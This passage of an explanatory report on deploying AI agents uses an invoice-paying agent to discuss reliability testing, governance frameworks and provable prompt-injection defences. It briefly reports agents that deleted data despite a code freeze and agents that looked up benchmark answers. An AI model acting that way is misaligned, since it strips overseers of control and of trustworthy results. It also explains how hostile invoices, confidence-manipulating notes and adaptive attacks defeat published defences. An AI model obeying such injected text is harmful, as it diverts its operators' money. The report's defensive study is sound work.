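Results at a single target can also mislead. Most systems used only a limited number of confidence values, so the threshold could move only in steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen gave much higher reliability than the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and met the target only if people reviewed everything. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

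The 76% target is also far too low for most business-critical work. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed people to review more than 90% of cases. No policy could score above 90%, because the researchers assumed that reviewers would be wrong in a tenth of cases. On this evidence, none of the systems could take over much of the auditing at a standard a hospital would accept. The study makes a stronger case for the method than for using any of these agents.

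### Measuring the invoice agent

Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer tests its agent on 1,000 old invoices and finds that 200 results are wrong. It sends the 300 results with the lowest confidence to clerks, and these include 150 of the errors, or three quarters. If the clerks correct every error they see, 50 errors remain and final accuracy is 95%. In the terms of the formula, 650 of the 700 accepted results are right, so

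R = 0.70 × 650/700 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.95

Checking 300 invoices chosen at random would catch about 60 errors and bring accuracy to 86%. The other nine points, which bring it to 95%, come entirely from the agent's ability to flag doubtful results. If only 90% of the invoices the clerks review end up right, accuracy falls from 95% to 92%.

At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25 hours a month, compared with about 83 hours for handling all 1,000 invoices by hand. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the 50 remaining errors are. READY's basic formula gives them all the same weight, although paying €48,000 instead of €4,800 is far more serious than filing an invoice under the wrong department. Chatrath and colleagues allow a company to add a limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But 1,000 invoices would include only about ten such cases, too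 few to estimate that average with confidence.

Showing that errors are rare takes a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of results are right, the manufacturer would need 299 test invoices without a single error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For 99.9% it would need about 3,000, or three months of invoices. For 99.999%, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for unsupervised high-stakes work, it would need about 300,000, or 25 years of invoices. Running the same invoice many times would not help, because repeated runs show how much the agent varies on that invoice, not how it would handle others.

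The manufacturer has an advantage over the designers of public benchmarks because it already knows what it paid on its old invoices. It should still check a sample of those records by hand, since clerks make mistakes and the agent would lose points for correct answers that differ from the records. It should also block the agent's access to past payments during the test. Otherwise the agent could look up the answers, as some agents did in the GAIA tests.

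The timing of human review also matters. Chatrath and colleagues tested policies in which a person reviews finished work, which suits an invoice agent that places payments in a queue. It would not have helped SaaStr or PocketOS, whose agents deleted the data before anyone could look. If people approve or correct individual steps while the agent works, their decisions change what the agent does next, so the company has to run its tests with that oversight in place. The researchers leave large trials of this kind to future work.

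Test results also go out of date. Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests after any material change to the model, the tools or the kind of work. That could be expensive for a research preview, since previews change often. If a company cannot find out when the model has changed, it cannot know whether its results still apply.

### When an attacker chooses the case

All these figures describe ordinary work. READY defines reliability as the chance of success on a case drawn at random from the work a company normally receives. In an attack, however, the attacker chooses the case. The agent could process 3,000 genuine invoices without an error and still follow the hidden note in the hostile invoice every time.

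Having a clerk review payments only when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold might not catch the hostile invoice either. The invoice could cause the model to output a high confidence score, and the payment would then skip the clerk. An attacker who knew about the threshold could add a sentence instructing the model to report 100%.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study and use "safety" only for the harm an agent does in normal use and when tools fail by accident. They also warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too soon. Chatrath and colleagues limit a READY result to the kind of cases in the sample and do not intend it to replace a security review.

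The manufacturer could add hostile invoices to its test, but a single score for hostile and genuine invoices would hide the problem. An agent that handled 1,000 genuine invoices correctly and failed on all ten hostile ones would still score 99%. The two results have to stay separate, and the reliability of the hostile-invoice result depends on the quality of the test attacks.

Measurement works better alongside enforced limits. The approved list of accounts guards against the hidden note, and a trial on old invoices can measure how often the agent makes errors the list cannot prevent, such as misreading amounts or matching invoices to the wrong order.

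## The case for deciding by the organisation's controls

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has done well on old invoices and can pay only approved accounts. One Friday evening, a fault in the order system makes every paid order look unpaid, and the agent starts paying the month's invoices a second time. Each payment goes to an approved supplier and matches an order, so no limit stops it. The trial did not reveal this problem because the fault did not exist then. The loss depends on how soon somebody notices, whether that person can switch the agent off, and who calls the bank.

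People who work on governance and security operations therefore argue that an agent, however capable, is ready only when the organisation using it can authorise, watch, stop and answer for it. At the manufacturer, a manager would have to approve the agent for a stated job, and staff would need to see what it is doing. Someone on duty would need the power to cut off its access, and a named person would have to explain and correct its mistakes.

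The main argument for this view is that tests and enforced limits cover only the problems that testers and programmers anticipated. A company that can notice and stop an agent has some protection against problems they didn't anticipate. Companies already apply similar controls to their staff. They often don't let a clerk who enters an invoice also approve the payment, however honest and skilled the clerk is.

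### From launch reviews to the ML Test Score

Software companies reviewed new services along these lines long before they had agents. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a production readiness review, in which the engineers who will run a service examine its monitoring, emergency response and capacity, among other things. They can ask the developers for improvements before they accept responsibility for the service.

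In 2017 Eric Breck and four colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a similar review for machine-learning systems. It has 28 tests, seven each on data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 1 point in monitoring scores 1 overall, even if it has 7, 6 and 5 in the other sections. Breck and colleagues described a system that scores zero as more of a research project than a production system.

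Earlier frameworks were written mostly for systems that make predictions. Agents also take actions, so newer frameworks have more rules about what an agent is allowed to do and who can stop it.

### What current frameworks require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which divides risk management into four functions. A company assigns responsibility for AI risks (govern), works out where and how a system could cause harm (map), assesses those risks (measure), and decides whether to go ahead and how to respond to problems (manage). The framework has no pass mark because NIST leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

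NIST has since begun work specifically on agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in the year, asked the public for information on securing agents, and invited comments on a paper about agents' identities. These steps gather evidence and do not set requirements.

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues replied to NIST in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They want companies to set minimum reliability scores that an agent must reach before it moves from testing to production, with higher minimums for agents that handle money. They also argue that NIST's existing frameworks do not fully cover harm caused by agents that nobody has attacked. Their model is IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that ties a system's target probability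 of failure to the consequences of a dangerous failure.

Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, so an assessment against it does end in a pass or a fail. But the certificate covers the organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits, not the safety of a particular agent. A vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell an agent that follows the hidden note in the hostile invoice.

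Singapore's government gives more detailed advice about agents in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026 and last updated in June. IMDA advises companies to assess how much harm an agent could do, whether they could reverse its actions, and how much it decides for itself. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves.

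IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, and recommends denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable. But it accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable, so this framework also describes a process. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

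Dayos, a business automation company in IMDA's case studies, set its agent's controls by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos does not report how often the agent made mistakes.

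Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records each step. The manufacturer's finance director could authorise each payment run in a similar way, with a ceiling based on the orders due for payment. The ceiling would have limited the double payments on Friday evening, unless the software had calculated it from the same faulty order records.

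The strictest advice is in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. *Careful adoption* advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This rules out whole categories of work rather than setting a numerical pass mark. Taken literally, it would keep the manufacturer's agent away from payments, whatever its test results.

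However, the same guidance recommends that a person and several agents all approve any high-stakes action, so the agencies seem to expect that many organisations will use agents for more than low-risk tasks. The agencies are cautious partly because they think gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

### A checklist from testing to rollback

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives companies a more practical list of ten questions. Most of them depend on the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results. The table turns the questions into tasks and applies them to the invoice agent, using illustrative details.

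| Phase | What the company should do | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Record every run in a searchable form | Store each tool call and result by invoice and date |
| Before deployment | Identify likely failures with people who know the work | List double payments, misread totals and hidden notes |
| Before deployment | Set acceptance criteria | Require 99% of invoices to be right and no payments outside the approved list |
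| Before deployment | Test the whole workflow in a staging environment | Use a copy of the mailbox and order system, with no connection to the bank |
| Before deployment | Decide what people must review and prepare a rollback | Have a clerk approve large payments, and keep the previous version of the agent |
| Early use | Monitor trajectories | Send an alert if the agent pays twice for one order |
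| Early use | Collect users' reports of failures | Link a supplier's complaint to the run that caused it |
| Early use | Try to correct failed runs | Let the agent reread an invoice it could not match |
| Later use | Turn past runs into reusable lessons | Add a note about one supplier's unusual layout |
| Later use | Report how thorough the testing was | Count the suppliers, layouts and types of failure that the tests covered |

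A staging environment is a copy of the live system, so mistakes made there do no harm. Testers there should check what the agent changed as well as what it reported. The agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, helps staff find the cause of a failure. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50.

The checklist sets no thresholds. Each company chooses its own acceptance criteria, so a company could complete every item with weak tests. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, performance and resilience.

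A person should check the bank record before the agent retries a payment, so that it does not pay twice. Lessons from past runs change how the agent behaves, so staff would have to test it again. Huo and colleagues ask who audits an agent that changes its own behaviour, but leave the question open.

They barely cover gradual rollout, which IMDA and the cyber agencies both recommend. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to increase an agent's access and independence in steps, and to reduce them again after failures. The manufacturer could start with five suppliers and add more each month, but it should decide beforehand what would make it cut back. For example, after a single duplicate payment, the agent might go back to preparing drafts. Otherwise, after each failure, the staff who want to keep the agent will decide whether it was serious.

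The cyber agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. That would restore the agent's old behaviour, but it would not bring back money that had already left the bank.

### How the ProofAgent Index works

A release manager who follows all this advice will have test results from engineers and checklists from compliance staff, but no agreed way to combine them. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index as a way to do so. Bousetouane has an interest in the index's success through an affiliation with ProofAgent.ai, which develops the index and the software that calculates it.

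The index combines four scores from 0 to 100. In this illustration, the manufacturer's agent does well on the first three, but nobody monitors it at weekends and nobody has tested how to stop it.

| Score | What it measures | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (E) | Behaviour in tests, including attacks | 95 |
| Context (Q) | Quality of the agent's instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and safeguards | 90 |
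| Compliance (C) | Evidence that the agent meets laws, policies and other rules | 85 |
| Governance (G) | Ownership, approval, monitoring, incident response and rollback | 30 |

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 75. Bousetouane uses the geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down further. With equal weights, the calculation is

raw score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4) = (95 × 90 × 85 × 30)^(1/4) ≈ 68

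In Bousetouane's experiments, an agent needs a score of 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". These thresholds are default policy values and do not correspond to any known rate of harm. At 68, the invoice agent would be ready with caveats even though nobody has tested how to stop it. It would still pass if its governance score fell to 25. *The ML Test Score* uses the lowest section score as the overall score, which would give the agent 30 on its current scores.

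Bousetouane deals with such cases through hard blocks, which are defects that prevent release whatever the average. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the rules on tool use, an unresolved governance finding, and a model that is not capable enough for the level of risk. A hard block caps the final score just below the lower threshold:

final score = min(raw score, 65 − 1) = min(68, 64) = 64

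If the reviewers record the untested stop procedure as an unresolved governance finding, the invoice agent is blocked. The software also reports the raw score, so the manufacturer can still see progress. Raising governance from 30 to 60 would lift the raw score from 68 to 81, but the final score would stay at 64 until the company resolved the finding.

Missing evidence also prevents release. If the manufacturer had no compliance evidence, the software would mark the assessment incomplete and apply a cap that blocks release until somebody supplied the evidence, rather than average the other three scores. A company therefore cannot improve its result by leaving out an awkward test.

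### What the ProofAgent validation shows

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations of an agent, covering two fields (healthcare and finance), three Llama models from 2024 and 2025, and two levels of context. The weaker context had vague instructions and few safeguards. The stronger one had better instructions, reference material, tool descriptions, safeguards and governance evidence.

Each configuration faced 25 test turns designed to trap it, and the results went into its index score. It then faced ten different traps, which decided whether it passed or failed. Four configurations passed and eight failed. Bousetouane used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the index predicted these outcomes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing configuration has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The index had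 an AUC of 0.98, because the scores ranked 31 of the 32 possible pairs correctly and tied on the other.

The published scores for the 12 configurations contradict a figure that Bousetouane uses as evidence that readiness depends on more than behaviour in tests. Bousetouane reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the evaluation score alone, lower than the full index's. But every configuration that failed has an evaluation score of 52.04 or lower, and every one that passed has 96 or higher, so evaluation alone separates them perfectly. Its AUC is 1, slightly higher than the full index's. The hard-block cap doesn't affect the ranking either, because all six blocked configurations already had raw scores below 57.

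Unsurprisingly, the other scores add nothing here, because the pass or fail result depended on how the agent behaved when it faced more traps, and a tested rollback procedure would not change that. Good governance should reduce the damage after something goes wrong, which this experiment did not measure. A better test would compare losses at companies with such controls to losses at similar companies without them.

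A larger run of 10,000 turns gives better evidence about context. Agents made errors in 65.74% of turns with the weaker context and 17.84% with the stronger one. For the middle-sized model, the rate fell from 49.79% to 0.54%. The smallest model still made errors in 52.13% of turns with the stronger context, so good instructions and documents could not make up for a weak model. Because the test used deliberate traps, these rates should be much higher than in ordinary work. The experiment changed several parts of the context at once, so it cannot show which parts helped.

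### How much vendors disclose

A company can measure its own governance, but it depends on the vendor for evidence about how the agent was built and tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for that evidence for the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

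These figures describe the end of 2025, and some vendors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published much more since. But a buyer who applied Bousetouane's missing-evidence rule to public documents alone would have had to reject most products in the index.

The buyer has other ways to get evidence. A vendor may share unpublished results with a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement, and the manufacturer can run its own tests in staging. IMDA recommends asking vendors to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. It also suggests checking for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, IMDA advises a company to find another product or give the agent less to do. The manufacturer might then let the agent read invoices but not prepare payments.

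### When the paperwork is complete and the agent is unsafe

The most serious objection to this approach is that an organisation can produce excellent documents about a dangerous agent. One example is Bousetouane's configuration of the smallest model in healthcare with the stronger context. It had the highest scores of all 12 configurations for context (92), compliance (92) and governance (93), but it failed its test on the unseen traps, with an evaluation score of only 52.04. The index still rated it ready with caveats because the geometric mean was 80.

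Part of the governance evidence comes from a file in which the company describes its agent, including whether a person oversees it. If the manufacturer names an owner who left last year, the file will still look complete. SaaStr's code freeze had a similar weakness, because no software enforced it.

Even a full audit log can give false reassurance. The cyber agencies describe an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts and never reviews those permissions. An attacker takes control of a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these actions under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

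Supporters of organisational controls can reply that hard blocks stop good documents from hiding a dangerous defect, but this works only if somebody has found the defect and put it on the list. Bousetouane lists insufficient capability as a reason to block release, yet when the smallest model had the stronger context, it failed in both fields and no block applied. A minimum evaluation score of, say, 90 would have caught both failures.

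A better reply is that a company should test its controls in operation. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work, and the cyber agencies recommend rehearsing the response to a compromised agent. The manufacturer could start a false payment run in staging without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to notice it and stop it. The result would show more than a written procedure could, and it would put a figure on the possible loss:

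possible loss = payments per hour × average payment × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

Suppose the agent starts making 30 duplicate payments an hour that Friday evening, averaging €4,800 each. If staff take 30 minutes to notice and 10 minutes to stop it, the agent sends 20 duplicates, worth €96,000. If nobody looks until Monday morning, it could repeat all 1,000 of the month's payments, worth €4.8 million. The suppliers might return most of the money, but the company could run out of cash first.

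By the same formula, this approach is weakest against a loss that happens in a single payment, as with the hostile invoice. Monitoring and a quick stop can prevent most of a loss that builds up over a weekend, but if the bank processes the payment immediately, the €4,800 may be gone before an alert reaches anyone. The manufacturer would have to block the payment with an enforced limit or hold it in the queue until somebody had checked it.

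## Whether any defence against prompt injection can be verified

A vendor, a security engineer and a buyer can each mean something different by a "verified" defence. The vendor may mean that few attacks succeeded in its tests. The engineer may mean a proof that ordinary software enforces a stated rule. The buyer may expect a guarantee that the model will never obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

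| Meaning of "verified" | Example for the invoice agent | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack success rate in tests | 1% of the hostile invoices we tried diverted a payment | Yes, for the attacks tested |
| Proof about the software | No payment can go to an account outside the approved list | Yes, for stated rules and under stated assumptions |
| Proof about the model | The model will never follow an instruction in an invoice | No |

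### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. They used automated methods that revised each attack according to how the defence responded, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

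| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
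| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 98% of the time.

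*ROPE* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, cites a paper on another defence, MELON, that has the words "provable defense" in its title. A buyer who sees such a phrase should ask exactly what the proof covers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing power it would take. The 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign is therefore not the chance that an attacker's first hostile invoice would succeed. But it does show that the 2% rate reported by MetaSecAlign's developers reflected little more than resistance to one fixed set of attacks.

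Automated attacks can miss weaknesses too. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less help. It learned only whether its injections had worked, and it had six rounds to improve them. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Only 4.6% succeeded on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker that reached 71% in the earlier study could also see the filter's confidence score. Across these tests, attacks against PIGuard succeeded between 0% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, the tasks and what the attacker knew.

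A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so almost any filter would have looked excellent. A buyer should also ask for the undefended rate and the defence's effect on ordinary work. With PIGuard or Protect AI's filter installed, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

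Systems that restrict an agent's actions resisted attacks better. Three of them, Progent, ROPE and DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every type of task. ROPE checks where the values in a tool call came from, and DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent.

How much the user's request specifies also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user left the action to an outside document. The invoice agent falls between these cases because the manufacturer decides that the agent should pay, but the invoice supplies the amount and, unless there is an approved list, the account.

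### The invoice calculation at 28%

With the 28% from the PIGuard test in place of the original 1%, the vendors' illustrative calculation becomes

Expected monthly loss = 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 28% × $50,000 = $28,000

That is up from $1,000, and far more than the about $5,000 the agent saves each month. If attackers noticed and sent 100 hostile invoices a month instead of two, the expected loss would be $1.4 million.

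The 28% comes from a small, old model and a filter that the manufacturer might never use, so it is not a forecast for a current agent. By the same formula, the savings cover the expected fraud only if the real success rate stays below 5% with two hostile invoices a month, or below 0.1% with 100.

### What zero successful attacks prove

Showing that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time takes thousands of attempts without a success. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a result on that scale in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them by chat. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten.

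The researchers tested nine configurations, one of which had no defence. Each defence that relied on instructing the model or screening its input eventually gave way on its own, after between 39 and 277 rounds. An output filter, written in ordinary code, blocked any response that contained text from the instructions, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000. Three of those runs used the filter alone.)

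The rule of three, a shortcut for the calculation behind the manufacturer's 299 error-free test invoices, shows what a result like this proves. If n independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the 15,000 attacks were independent, the true rate for attacks like those in the test would very probably be below 3/15,000, or 0.02%.

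An attacker who adapts violates the assumption that messages are independent, because each message builds on the ones before. It may be fairer to count whole campaigns. The filter alone withstood three, which rules out only a success rate above about 63% per campaign, at 95% confidence.

Another defence in the same study shows how misleading a run of failed attacks can be. It placed security rules at both the start and end of the model's instructions, and it prevented a serious leak for 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks. At that point the rule of three would have put the rate of serious leaks below about 0.11%. In the next round the attacker found a message that worked, and a real attacker could have sent it again.

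*The LLMbda Calculus* counts its results more cautiously. With two of three models, its agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs where the attack had a realistic chance of succeeding. These runs covered 47 combinations of task and attack, three times each, so the paper treats 47 as the sample size and puts the resistance rate between 92.4% and 100%. Up to 7.6% of similar attacks might therefore still succeed.

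The output filter's perfect score is also partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. The filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the response could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a security testing company that the paper recommends.

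The study tested whether a user could extract secrets, not whether a document could hijack an agent's tools. Exact matching is better suited to payments than to secrets, because a thief can decode an encoded password, while a bank needs the real account number to make a payment. If ordinary code compares the account number in every payment with the approved list, the attacker gains nothing by disguising it.

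The paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke is too strong for combinations of defences. When the researchers combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where revealing one exact secret scored 0.30, so no secret came out word for word.

### The adaptive test of Progent

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules, so an attacker has to do more than manipulate the agent's model. Narisetty and colleagues tested it in June 2026 with an attack meant to make the model that writes Progent's rules allow a harmful action. They used eight user tasks from each of three kinds of simulated work and ran the whole test three times.

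| Simulated work | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. These results are encouraging, but the adaptive attack may have been weak. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to act. Ma and colleagues' automated attacks succeeded more often, at 7.7%, although on a different model.

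The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent because no attack on them worked even without it. Repeating the test three times showed that the results were stable but added no new attacks. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they write that the result does not establish that systems like Progent are harder to beat than filters. They name two stronger tests that nobody had yet run on Progent: an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, and an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

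### Proofs about the software

Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only to the exact rule and conditions it specifies.

*The LLMbda Calculus* provides a control program for agents and proves security properties of the program that actually runs. The researchers checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Such proofs are useful because enforcement code can have subtle gaps, such as one the paper describes in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret makes the program skip that step, the variable keeps its old value and CaMeL still treats it as public, but an attacker can infer the secret from the unchanged value.

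The researchers then ran 1,296 attacks on an agent built on their program, using simulated banking tasks and three models. Two succeeded. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan never included the tool the attacker needed, so those attacks had little chance anyway.

In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan had explicitly marked the file as trusted so that it could do what the user asked, so the attacks did not contradict the proof. When the plan did not mark the file as trusted, the attack failed, but the agent could not do the genuine task either. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack outside their system's scope. The manufacturer's agent would be vulnerable to it if it paid whatever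 account an invoice gave.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if anything an attacker can learn through injection could also be learned by sending the twin some other message. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass, because the twin would send it too, but an assistant fails if it can be tricked into adding a password reset code to its reply.

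Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent with a fixed plan is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that no secret affects when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker cannot see exactly when the agent acts. Removing the tools later is not enough, because an injected call could come first.

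The manufacturer would have to withdraw the payment tool as soon as the agent opened an invoice, so the agent could never pay one. Dongol points out that a system also counts as secure if it blocks every action, so a company has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. The proof also covers only leaks of information, not attacks that make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything, such as sending €4,800 to the wrong account.

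*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies which rules a filter on a model's output can enforce perfectly, blocking everything forbidden and passing everything permitted. If the model can produce any text, such a filter is possible only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether the rule forbids it. "Never pay an account outside this list" meets that condition, because software only has to compare account numbers. No filter can perfectly enforce "Never state a falsehood", because no algorithm can decide the truth of every statement, even in arithmetic.

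Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so an imperfect filter may still be useful. They also show that software can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to coding agents, using rules whose properties can be proved in Lean, but its guarantee covers only actions the system can trace.

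### Proofs about the model

To prove that a model will never obey injected text, someone would first have to define exactly what counts as obeying it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a formal definition of separating instructions from data among its open research questions. This is difficult because some data contains requests the model should act on. For example, a model that ignored every request in an invoice would be useless for paying suppliers.

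Some researchers argue that no proof of this kind is possible for models of the current design. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts trusted instructions and outside text into the same kind of internal numbers. Suppose a perfect judge sees some of these numbers and has to decide which source they came from. If both sources are equally likely, the judge's error rate is

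minimum error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the numbers from the two sources differ. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools will stay the same when a text is reworded or encoded without changing its meaning. Their argument has two weak points. They assume without proof that the numbers overlap in the later stages of the model's processing. They also argue that finite training cannot cover infinitely many rewordings, which is a good reason to doubt that training can provide a guarantee but does not show that every model will fail.

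*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that learn to tell commands from data within a single stream of text. It argues that an attacker can always write something that such a system has a nonzero chance of treating as a command. The theorem doesn't establish how large that chance is, so it could be too small to matter or large enough to ruin a company.

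In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result, which they checked in Lean. They show that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every unsafe prompt safe.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe only if the score is below 0.5. The program leaves prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged some prompt with a score of exactly 0.5, which is not safe. With further assumptions, Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts can get through. But the theorem does not apply to training, to filters that reject a prompt outright or to checks on a model's output, so the manufacturer could still use a filter that refuses suspicious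 invoices.

None of these results rules out a secure agent. Pant and colleagues exempt agents whose tool calls need approval from software outside the model, and models built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. But even perfect separation would not fully protect the manufacturer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data, such as a false account number, can still corrupt the details of a tool call when the agent follows no outside instructions.

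### What each side can claim

Vendors can fairly claim that their newer models resist many attacks that worked on older ones. Most of the models in the independent tests are now out of date, and some vendors run their own adaptive tests. But vendors cannot treat a low attack success rate as a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Their case would be much stronger if independent experts with full knowledge of the safeguards and plenty of time and money repeated Nasr and colleagues' study on current agents and failed to break them. It would be much weaker if the experts found even a few attacks that anyone could reuse.

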